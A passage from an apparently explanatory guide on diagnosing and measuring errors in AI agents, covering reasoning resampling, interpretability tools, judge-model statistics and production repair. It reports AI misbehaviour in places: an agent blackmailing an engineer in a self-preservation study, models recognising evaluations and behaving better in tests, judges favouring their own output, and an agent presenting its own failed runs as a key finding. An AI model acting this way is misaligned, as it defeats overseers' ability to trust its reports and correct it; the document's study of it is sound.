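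A model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea was gone from the rest of the reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove, fewer than any other kind. Removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). With only two outcomes, each about equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 would be a shift of around 3 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one about emailing Kyle a threat, had a larger effect on the outcome.

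Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding about sentences, since a model could have a motive that its text doesn't express. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about confessions, because even the reasons these models stated before acting had almost no effect on what they did, and a reason stated afterward can't have had any.

They also found that handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had little effect, even when they expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point worked much better, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. So if an engineer types "check the customer's email address first" into an agent's reasoning and the agent ignores it, the engineer can't conclude that the thought would make no difference if the agent produced it itself.

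Another of their experiments shows how a hint can affect an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. The researchers found 40 questions on which a hint made a small DeepSeek model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 answers, and repeated this with progressively more sentences. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually. The hint had biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider, rather than introducing the error in a single sentence, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when a hint was present.

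In the experiment with the Christmas document, if the engineer deletes the document but keeps the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, some of the document's influence remains in that reasoning, and the measured effect will be too small. The samples without the document therefore have to start from a point before the agent first read it.

A model's reasoning can carry useful information about an influence it never mentions. Macar and colleagues had a small Qwen model decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different ethnicity and gender. Models almost never mention such bias. But certain sentences, such as remarks that a candidate was overqualified, pushed the decision towards no, and some of these were more common for one group. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity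 and gender, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The figure comes from a regression, which is weaker evidence of cause than resampling.

Resampling every sentence in a 50-sentence piece of reasoning takes 5,000 continuations, and more if deleted ideas keep returning. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend resampling for later analysis rather than live monitoring. The method also requires the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through, which is straightforward with an open model but usually impossible for customers of a closed one.

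### Inspecting the activations

All the methods so far use only the model's input and output text. The model's developer can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing that text. With the stored prompt and the model's weights, the developer can recompute every activation, apart from small rounding differences. In Kalman's sense, the state is completely observable, because the developer can measure every component directly. However, the components are hard to interpret because nobody has labelled them.

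*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced a way to label some of them. The method uses a replacement model trained to imitate parts of the original. The replacement consists of features, units that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose points are the active features and whose arrows show how strongly each feature contributed to others and finally to the output. They can check the graph by changing a feature in the original model and observing the effect on the output.

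In 2025 Anthropic used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two sets of features work in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over.

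Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but not the calculation Claude had done. There was no rule to break or blame to avoid. Claude probably learned to add and to explain addition from different examples, and nothing in training required the two to match. An agent's explanation of why it deleted a volume could be wrong for the same reason, even if the agent is not hiding anything.

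Attribution graphs take too long to interpret for most debugging. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method still captured only a fraction of the computation. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The average model call in TraceLab's coding sessions had a prompt of about 154,000 tokens, more than a thousand times as long as the prompts in Anthropic's estimate.

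Newer methods try to make activations easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the outputs of earlier tools still need a lot of interpretation, and presents a tool that turns an activation directly into a written description. One model writes the description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two models are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original, so the description has to preserve much of the original's information.

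Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, even when they couldn't see the model's training data.

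The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the descriptions indicated the model took the task for an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. This is useful to a team that wants to know why an agent behaves well in tests and worse afterwards. But *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns that a description can contain false claims and can change with the layer of the model it comes from. One sentence about one activation is therefore weak evidence, though a theme that recurs in many descriptions deserves investigation. That makes the tool better suited to auditing a model's general behaviour than to explaining Anna Berg's refund.

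Other methods answer narrower questions with less computation. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin on linear probes, the simple classifiers that Zheng and colleagues used to find faulty steps. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe of its activations predicted whether the model would use a hint. The probe was as accurate as a language model that read all the reasoning afterwards, and a probe applied after the reasoning was more accurate than the language model. Probes take very little computation, but a team has to decide what to look for and collect labelled examples. A probe trained to detect reliance on a hint would not reveal a cause the team hadn't thought of.

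*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that translates the activations at successive layers into words for each token of the reasoning. This shows which ideas emerge inside the model and whether they reach the text. A classifier then uses these patterns to find where the reasoning starts to depart from the computation. The method worked across several datasets and kinds of model. An engineer would find a warning at a particular sentence more useful than a single score for the whole text.

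A debugger is still far easier to use. It can stop Cloudflare's proxy at the failing line and show that the list has more than 200 features and the limit is 200, using variable names that a programmer chose. It can show the exact value of any variable the programmer asks about. Descriptions of a model's activations are approximate, cover only part of the computation, and use names that researchers or another model supplied afterwards.

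Access is another obstacle, because only the developer can inspect a closed model. Anyone with enough hardware can inspect an open one, and Anthropic's researchers have released trained versions of their description tool for several open models. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane had the confession, Railway had the API request, Cursor's software had assembled the prompts, and Anthropic had the weights. An investigator would have needed both the exact prompt and the weights to examine the activations behind that command.

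## Measuring errors of judgement in live traffic

Working out why an agent made a mistake can take days, so a company needs to know which mistakes are common enough to be worth investigating. Status codes don't help count these mistakes, because a request returns 200 whether the agent's answer is right or wrong.

Suppose the online shop from the refund example now has its agent answer all support emails, and the agent handled 10,000 conversations last month. The error rate was close to zero. The manager wants to know how many of those customers got a wrong or unwanted answer. (All the shop's figures are invented.)

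### No single right answer

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right. For a function that adds 20% tax to a price, the oracle is arithmetic, since 100 euros must become 120. Huo and colleagues describe the oracle problem as especially acute for agents, because a question can have many equally acceptable answers. A technical lead and a product manager may also need different answers to the same question. Requiring one exact wording will reject good replies, but a test that accepts any polite reply about a refund will accept the one Anna Berg received.

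Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem by checking a relation between runs instead of an expected answer. For example, rewording Anna's email should not change who gets the money. An engineer can test this without defining a good reply, but needs several runs of each wording because the agent's choices vary. An agent that pays Anders every time would still pass, so the shop has to decide what it considers wrong before it can count wrong answers.

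### From free notes to yes-or-no criteria

Two members of the shop's support staff begin by reading 100 randomly chosen conversations, including the tool results. Whenever something went wrong, they write a note in their own words. They don't use a prepared list of faults, because with one they would tend to find only the faults on it. Afterwards they group similar notes into failure types and turn each type into a yes-or-no question.

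| Notes | Failure type | Criterion (yes means failure) |
|---|---|---|
| "Promised delivery on Friday, but the tracking result has no date"; "said the lamp was in stock without checking" | Unsupported claim | Did the agent state a date, price or stock level that no tool result contains? |
| "Paid the wrong A. Berg"; "refunded two kettles when only one was broken" | Wrong refund | Did the agent refund anyone but the sender, or more than it owed? |
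| "Customer asked for a person twice and got another standard reply" | No handover | Did the customer ask for a person without reaching one? |

The sample has to be large enough to include the less common types of error. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. With 300 conversations, that chance falls to 5%.

Yes-or-no answers are easier to count and compare than marks out of five, but an average over many criteria can be misleading. The research group Epoch AI graded models on tasks from its own work against the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the rubric items on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. If the shop had ten criteria and the agent passed each one 99% of the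 time, nearly 10% of conversations could still contain a failure. The shop therefore also counts the conversations that fail at least one criterion.

### Why the criteria change

The staff will probably revise these criteria as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) named this habit "criteria drift". The researchers watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's output, to check how well GPT-3.5 had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

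Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they accepted outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

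Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to what the model produced. Sessions of about an hour with nine people are weak evidence for such a general claim, and a shop with a written refund policy should have less disagreement over criteria than people grading tweets. But the difficulty has little to do with GPT-3.5, so better models won't necessarily remove it.

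In the shop, the staff might at first count every unmet request for a person as a failure. Then they read several conversations in which the customer asked for a person, the agent solved the problem in its next message, and the customer thanked it, and they decide that these are not failures. If they apply the new rule only to new conversations, the measured failure rate will fall although the agent hasn't changed. They need to regrade the earlier conversations and record which version of the rule each label follows.

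### How far graders agree

To find out whether a criterion is clear, both staff members grade the same 100 conversations without consulting each other. Each marks 10 as failures, but only 6 are the same. They agree on those 6 and on the 86 conversations that neither marked, or 92% in total. This looks impressive until one asks how often they would agree by chance. If each had marked 10 conversations at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders used:

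κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Another measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.90 for the same grades. The two measures diverge when failures are rare, so a reported agreement of 0.9 means little unless the report names the measure.

In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, human graders agreed with one another on 79.3% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.56. The judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, agreed with the humans on 82.6%, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.67. Kappa and AC1 are close here because about 60% of the judgements were passes, so neither outcome was rare.

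*DialFork* (2026) compared a judge model with people at checking whether assistants had followed a set workflow. On 25 held-out conversations, the judge agreed with individual people more than they agreed with one another on two of three questions. On the third, which asked at which turn the trouble began, agreement was 0.82 between the judge and individual people and 0.89 between people. Twenty-five conversations are too few to show that the judge is better than a person on any of these questions, but they make it plausible that it is about as good.

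Matching a human grader is also a low standard when the humans disagree. The two staff members can use their eight disputed conversations to clarify the criterion before asking a model to apply it.

### Adding a judge model

Reading all 10,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 833 hours. The shop has people grade 400 random conversations, which takes about 33 hours, and has a judge model grade all 10,000.

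Ordinary code can replace the judge for some criteria. For example, it can check whether a refund went to the sender's account, and it will give the same answer every time. In the EvalGen study, participants preferred code for counts and formats, and some trusted it over their own grades for word limits. A language model can help write the code. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies that used models to decide whether software behaves correctly. In 65, the model wrote a check that another mechanism carried out, and in only 16 the model acted as the judge. In those 16, its verdicts relied on a specification, criteria from people, an earlier version of the software, or the model's own knowledge, so a team that gives a judge no criteria leaves the model to supply them.

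For the fuzzier criteria, the judge receives the conversation, the tool results, the criterion and a few graded examples. The examples must come from outside the 400, or the shop will overestimate the judge's accuracy. The comparison with the people's grades comes out as follows:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a failure | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| People found no failure | 18 | 342 | 360 |

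The judge catches 80% of real failures and clears 95% of good conversations. On all 10,000 conversations, it flags 1,200, or 12%.

### Correcting the count

The 12% includes good conversations that the judge flagged and leaves out failures that it missed. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches, and c the share of good conversations it clears. The share it flags, p, then has two parts:

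p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

The first part is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it also applies to medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), although they count correct answers instead of failures.

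The share of flags that are correct is sθ/p, or 0.80 × 0.0933 / 0.12, which is 62%. This share depends heavily on how common failures are. If the shop improved its agent until only 1% of conversations failed, the same judge would flag 5.75% of conversations (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), and only about 14% of those flags (0.008 / 0.0575) would be correct.

| Per 10,000 conversations | True rate 9.3% | True rate 1% |
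|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 933 | 100 |
| Failures flagged | 747 | 80 |
| Good conversations flagged | 453 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 14% |

The judge's two error rates are the same in both cases. In the second case, it raises about as many false alarms but has far fewer real failures to catch, so a team that reported the raw flags would overstate the failure rate almost sixfold, and its engineers might wrongly conclude that the judge had broken.

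Judges in published benchmarks have the same problem. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, compared its judge's verdicts with human labels on 300 answers, and the two agreed on 92.67%. The published figures imply that the judge caught 88 of 95 wrong answers and wrongly rejected 15 of 205 correct ones. At those error rates, if only 1% of the answers had been wrong, about 11% of the judge's rejections would have been right. This judge also had a reference answer to check against, which the shop's judge doesn't have.

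The raw rate can also be right by accident. If the true failure rate were 20%, the shop's judge would flag exactly 20% of conversations, because its 400 missed failures and 400 false alarms would cancel out. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares human and model graders by the ratio of their average scores over retail and telecom conversations. A ratio of 1 means the average scores are equal, but the graders may still have disagreed on individual conversations.

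If the shop only wants to know whether it meets a target, it can instead convert the target into a flag rate, using the rule in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). A target of at most 5% failures becomes a flag rate of at most 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 8.75%. A manager who compared the flag rate directly with 5% would reject an agent with no failures about half the time, because the judge's false alarms alone average 5%.

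### The uncertainty in a small labelled sample

The judge's 80% and 95% are themselves estimates from 40 failures and 360 good conversations. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the shop's terms is

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and failed conversations that people labelled. The terms in the square brackets are the uncertainties in the flag rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught. For the shop, the 95% margin is about 3.2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6.1% and 12.6%. Most of the margin comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, so running the judge on a million conversations would narrow it only to 3.1 points.

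The shop could also have ignored the judge and used the 400 human labels alone. They include 40 failures, a rate of 10% with a margin of 2.9 points. This is slightly more precise than the corrected figure, even though the judge graded 25 times as many conversations. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

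The judge is worthwhile here with a different calculation, which uses its error on the labelled conversations to correct its rate on all conversations. The judge flagged 12.5% of the 400 labelled conversations, while people marked 10% as failures, so its rate was 2.5 percentage points too high. It flagged 12% of all conversations, so the corrected failure rate is 9.5%.

| Method | Failure rate | 95% margin |
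|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | 10.0% | ±2.9 points |
| Judge, corrected for its two error rates | 9.3% | ±3.2 points |
| Judge, minus its average excess over people | 9.5% | ±2.6 points |

The subtraction works because the 400 conversations are a random sample of the same month. If the failure rate changes next month, the judge's average excess changes too, and the subtraction becomes biased. The correction for two error rates remains valid, and the shop can reuse its labels, as long as the judge still catches 80% of failures and clears 95% of good conversations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the failure rate together with the judge's error rates, using a few human labels and many judge labels.

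All these estimates are less reliable when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, a random sample of 400 conversations would contain about four failures, far too few to measure what share of failures the judge catches. The corrected estimate would have a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points, nearly three times the true rate. If the judge flagged 4.5% of conversations, the estimate would even be negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected rates and their margins of error can be unstable when the labelled set is small.

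At that point, the judge is more useful for choosing which conversations people read. If the staff read all 575 flagged conversations, they would find about 80 failures. They could then read 400 of the cleared ones. If they found no failures among those, the true failure rate in cleared conversations would probably be below 0.75%, or about 70 conversations. The overall rate would then lie between 0.8% and 1.5%. Reading 975 random conversations instead would turn up only about ten failures, giving engineers far fewer examples to use in repairing the agent.

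### Bias towards a model's own work

The correction assumes that the judge treats all conversations of the same quality alike, but judges can favour particular kinds of writing. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of other models in the same family, even after researchers accounted for the quality of the answers. A shop that uses the same model as agent and judge should therefore expect the judge to be somewhat lenient.

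Part of this may be a preference for machine-written text in general. Dataconomy's *new research finds ai prefers content from other ais* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between texts by people and texts by AI. Human evaluators were given the same choices without knowing who wrote the texts. They sometimes slightly preferred the AI's text, but the models preferred it much more strongly and consistently, so the quality of the writing can't explain the whole effect.

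Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce a judge's self-preference and could make it worse.

The causes of self-preference are less clear. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* considers several explanations. A model's own answers may really be better, which would explain part of the effect. Its own text may also be more familiar to it, or it may favour a certain style both when writing and when grading. *The Quiet Bundling* tested the effect of the author's name by telling coding agents who had written a piece of code. Claude graded code about the same whether it was credited to Claude or to its competitor Codex. Codex slightly favoured code credited to itself, but both gave somewhat higher grades when told that a person had written the code. If style causes most of the bias, hiding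 the author's name will not remove it.

Bias matters most when a team compares two agents. Suppose the shop is considering a new agent built on the same model as its judge. Both agents fail in 10% of conversations, but the judge catches 80% of the old agent's failures and only 60% of the new one's, because it is more likely to miss mistakes made by its own model. Including false alarms, it flags 12.5% of the old agent's conversations and 10.5% of the new one's. If the shop corrects both figures with the error rates it measured on the old agent, it gets 10% and 7.3%, and it switches agents for an improvement that doesn't exist. The shop needs separate human labels for the new agent. A judge from another company may reduce the problem, but only human labels can confirm that. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence, since several models can share the same bias. The judge in *AMA-Bench* agreed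 with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers, but both could have been wrong on some of those.

### What the judge doesn't receive

Some wrong verdicts come from missing evidence. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, found high agreement between a model and human graders. In one case where they differed, a customer's order would not go through, and the log was missing the agent's last reply. The model scored the agent 0 for proactiveness. The human grader gave a 1, inferring from experience that the agent had done more than the log showed. The researchers side with the human, but that score is also a guess about a missing message, and recording the reply would be a better remedy.

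An incomplete trace can also make bad work look good. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge who saw only the final write-up would have had little reason to object, but the experiment's settings and empty answers would have revealed the mistake. Deciding that an agent run like this failed is still easier than finding the step that caused the failure.

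### Database checks, complaints and human review

When the agent's job is to change a record, the shop can check the record and ignore the wording of its reply. Huo and colleagues mention two benchmarks, τ-bench and OSWorld, that assess the state of the system after a run. A test for the refund agent could start with a database that contains both Bergs, send the agent Anna's email, and require exactly one new refund, of 60 euros to customer 8203.

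The shop can enforce rules on live conversations even without knowing the correct end state of each one. For example, a refund must go to the sender's account and may not exceed the price paid. Checking such rules across all 10,000 conversations costs almost nothing. These checks are enough when the harm is visible in the record and the shop can write down the rule. They do not detect an invented delivery date in an email, and they may miss a correct refund that the agent issued without first checking the customer's identity.

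Customers notice some of what the rules and the judge miss, but few write in. Anna complained after a week, and Anders never did. If 10% of customers with a failed conversation complain, as do 0.5% of the rest, the shop receives about 93 justified complaints and 45 others. Two-thirds of the complaints are right, a slightly higher share than for the judge's flags, but they cover only a tenth of the failures. Complaints are enough to alert the shop to a new or serious fault, and Huo and colleagues advise linking each one to its trace and ranking them by frequency and business impact. The shop can't work out the failure rate from complaints, because their number also depends on how easy it is to complain. Ratings are even less reliable if customers like wrong answers, as OpenAI found when approval rose for a flattering model.

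Human review alone is enough when the shop needs only an approximate monthly rate, since 400 labels gave a margin of 2.9 points. It is too slow for daily monitoring, and detecting a small regression takes far more conversations, as with Claude's server faults. A judge can track the daily trend if failures are fairly common and the shop keeps the judge's model and prompt fixed. When either changes, the flag rate can move even if the agent hasn't changed, so people need to grade a new sample. They should also grade one when the agent changes or customers start asking about something new, because old labels can't measure how well the judge catches kinds of failure they don't include.

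## How teams operate and repair agents in production

A shop that knows its agent fails in about 9% of conversations still has to work out what to change, and many teams get stuck at this point. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. They collected evaluation data but often couldn't tell whether the prompt, document retrieval or the model had caused a failure.

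### What practitioners report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described an agent in production or a pilot. Most of these agents had little freedom, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person intervened and 47% taking fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance.

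A person can read a ten-step trace in a few minutes, so these teams have less need for automatic methods to find the faulty step than teams whose coding agents take 40 steps or more. People checked the output of 74% of the agents, including ordinary users such as engineers who read an agent's recommendation and carry it out. Judge models checked outputs for 52% of the agents, and every interviewed team with a judge also had people review some of the outputs. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

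The survey percentages are rough because every question was optional. Only 31 people answered the one about evaluation, so 74% means 23 agents, with a margin of about 15 percentage points. Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge because 11 of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, but that category also includes scalability, speed and computing resources. The interviews are better evidence about reliability. Teams described giving up capability to make their agents more dependable, for example by giving them read-only access to data or testing their changes in a sandbox first.

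More recent studies don't update these figures. Van der Maden and colleagues published in April 2026 but held their interviews between February and May 2025. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, 2026) analysed 234 conference talks, whose speakers have usually got an agent working. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists several other interview studies, but each had only six to twelve interviewees, and most focused on what engineers need. The figure for run length is probably the most out of date, since models can now work unattended for longer.

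### Three first-hand accounts

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information. The engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing to the live system. They also monitor patterns in the agents' decisions, without reading conversations, to protect users' privacy. But human testers noticed that early versions preferred content farms to authoritative sources such as academic PDFs.

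Anthropic began with only about 20 test queries, because early changes could raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. The formula used earlier for Claude's server faults gives about 12 trials per version to detect a jump that large, and about 900 to detect a later improvement from 80% to 85%. A team therefore has to enlarge its test set as its agent gets better.

A team writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommended in August 2026 that operators set alerts on cost first. The team found that sudden cost increases almost always came from a bug, such as an agent calling the same tool repeatedly. The team uses metrics for alerts and traces for debugging. A program checks every finished run for loops, tool errors and unusual cost, and people read only the runs it flags.

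Reading only the flagged runs saves a lot of time, but the shop would have missed the refund to Anders Berg, which took four model calls at the normal cost. The shop also needs to read some unflagged runs.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages. In one incident, a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page in place of the model's news input. The model turned the error page into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest without triggering any alarm.

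Wu analysed 22 incidents from April to June 2026, which had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The owner found about 70% of them by reading the output, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. Wu included only incidents in which all automatic indicators had stayed green for a time, so these figures don't show that the tests were useless. In a review of 15 incidents, existing checks had prevented none, but Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block 87% from recurring.

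### From a cost alert to a saved test

Another hypothetical case from the online shop shows how a team can repair an agent. The shop has started splitting large orders into two parcels. When a customer asks where such an order is, the agent passes the order number to a tracking tool that accepts only parcel numbers. The tool returns "not found", and the model often tries the same number again. In some runs it eventually stops retrying and gives the customer an invented delivery date.

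The shop has set an alert for any run that costs more than five times the recent average. A normal run has four model calls, but one run has 20. The total number of tokens a loop uses grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, as it does for stored prompts, though CNCF describes the growth as "geometric". If each call adds the same amount of text, 20 calls process 21 times as much prompt text as four. Caching reduces the bill, but the run still stands out.

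Conventional services have similar alerts, as well as limits that cut off repeated requests to a failing component. An agent also needs a limit on identical tool calls, because each call may succeed while the run makes no progress. According to CNCF, a fast loop can use up a budget before anyone responds to an alert.

By the end of the week, the alert has flagged 60 runs. Software can group a conventional program's crash reports by stack trace, because the same fault usually causes a failure in the same function. The wording of the model's replies varies from run to run, so the shop's engineer instead groups runs by their sequence of tool calls and errors. In 45 of the 60 runs, the tracking tool returned "not found" at least three times in a row. The engineer then compares the orders in those runs, as one would with failed web requests, and finds that nearly all had two parcels.

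The engineer also has to search the unflagged runs for "not found" followed by a promised date, because an agent that makes up a date after one failed call does the same harm while adding almost nothing to the cost of the run.

Next, the engineer saves one of the failed runs as a test. Conventional software teams routinely turn bugs into tests, but Huo and colleagues note that tools for viewing agents' traces are usually separate from the test suite, so developers rarely turn what they find there into automatic checks. The shop's test contains the customer's email, the order data and the versions of the prompt and model. It fails if the reply contains a delivery date that doesn't appear in any tool result, but it doesn't require particular wording.

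The shop also needs to test the limit on repeated calls, which it can do by replacing the model with prepared replies. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes this method, which makes the harness run the same way every time. If the prepared replies contain the same tool call three times, one run is enough to check that the harness blocks the third. The test can't show how the real model will react when a call is blocked.

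### Choosing what to change

The shop could change four things:

- the prompt, by telling the model to look up parcel numbers first
- the tracking tool, by having it accept an order number and return every parcel
- the agent's permissions, by blocking replies that contain an unsupported date
- the model

It is best to try fixing the tool first, because the change is ordinary code and affects only runs that track a parcel. A new line in the prompt applies to every conversation and may cause harm elsewhere, as the word limit in Claude Code did. Changing the model is riskier still. Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break existing agents, so some teams keep an old model running alongside the new one.

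The engineer has to treat the tool's description and error messages as part of the program, because the model reads and acts on them. Replacing "not found" with "this is an order number; request its parcels first" might be enough to stop the loop.

Once the tool has changed, the test can't reuse the tool's old reply, because the model would receive "not found" again and the test wouldn't show whether the repair worked. The engineer has to run the new tool on a copy of the order data.

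### How many clean runs are enough

Before changing anything, the engineer runs the saved case 50 times. The agent makes up a date in 15 runs, or 30%. A few clean runs after the change might just be luck.

Suppose the change did nothing and the agent still fails with probability p in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

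(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses in the second step because ln(1 − p) is negative. For p = 0.3, the probability of eight clean runs is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, which is slightly above the 5% limit. The probability of nine is 4.0%, so nine runs are enough. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so about 3/p runs are enough.

| Failure rate before the change | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
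|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 |

Engineers can use the same rule for intermittent faults in conventional software, such as those that depend on timing, but they need it much more often with agents.

Nine clean runs are evidence against a failure rate of 30%, but they don't show that the fault is gone. If the change had reduced the rate to 5%, all nine runs would still be clean 63% of the time. The shop should therefore decide what failure rate it can tolerate and use that as p. To show that fewer than 5% of such replies contain a made-up date, it needs 59 clean runs, whatever the rate was before.

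The old failure rate is also an estimate. If the engineer had seen 3 failures in 10 runs instead of 15 in 50, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%, and ruling out a 7% rate would take 42 clean runs. All these runs test a single email, so the engineer should also test emails from other customers and other phrasings of the question.

Trying many repairs makes a false success more likely. A useless change has a 4% chance of passing nine runs, so if an engineer tries ten useless changes, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them passes. The engineer should test any change that passes again with new runs.

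As the collection of saved failures grows, even a healthy agent becomes less likely to pass every test. Suppose the shop has 200 tests and a healthy agent independently fails each one 1% of the time. If every test runs once, all 200 pass only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Huo and colleagues compare this behaviour to flaky tests, which are conventional tests whose results can change between runs even though the program hasn't changed. Developers normally try to repair a flaky test, but a test of an agent may need an accepted failure rate and enough runs to check whether the agent stays within it.

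### Release and continued grading

The shop then releases the new tool to 5% of customers. Conventional services also release changes gradually, but their requests usually finish in seconds, so engineers can soon shut down the old version. An agent may be halfway through a long run when the new version is released. Anthropic therefore uses "rainbow deployments", which gradually move traffic to the new version while keeping both versions running.

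A small release can expose widespread new faults, but it gives little evidence that a rare fault has been fixed. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations concern split orders, about five of them will reach the new version in a month. Even if the repair had no effect, there would be a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five were free of the fault. The repeated test runs give much stronger evidence that the repair worked.

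After the full release, the shop keeps counting "not found" replies and grading a sample of conversations. Every request returns a status code at no extra cost, but grading takes money and staff time, and people have to check the judge model periodically. Pan and colleagues describe some teams that divide this work sensibly. The judge model assigns a confidence level to each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

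The checks can fail silently. In Wu's system, 67 checks had run empty commands for months and reported no problems. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to see whether each alarm goes off. The shop could do the same by inserting a made-up delivery date into a test conversation.

### Tools for each part of the work

Wang and colleagues list open-source tools in their survey of agent logging. The table groups some of them by function.

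| Function | Examples |
|---|---|
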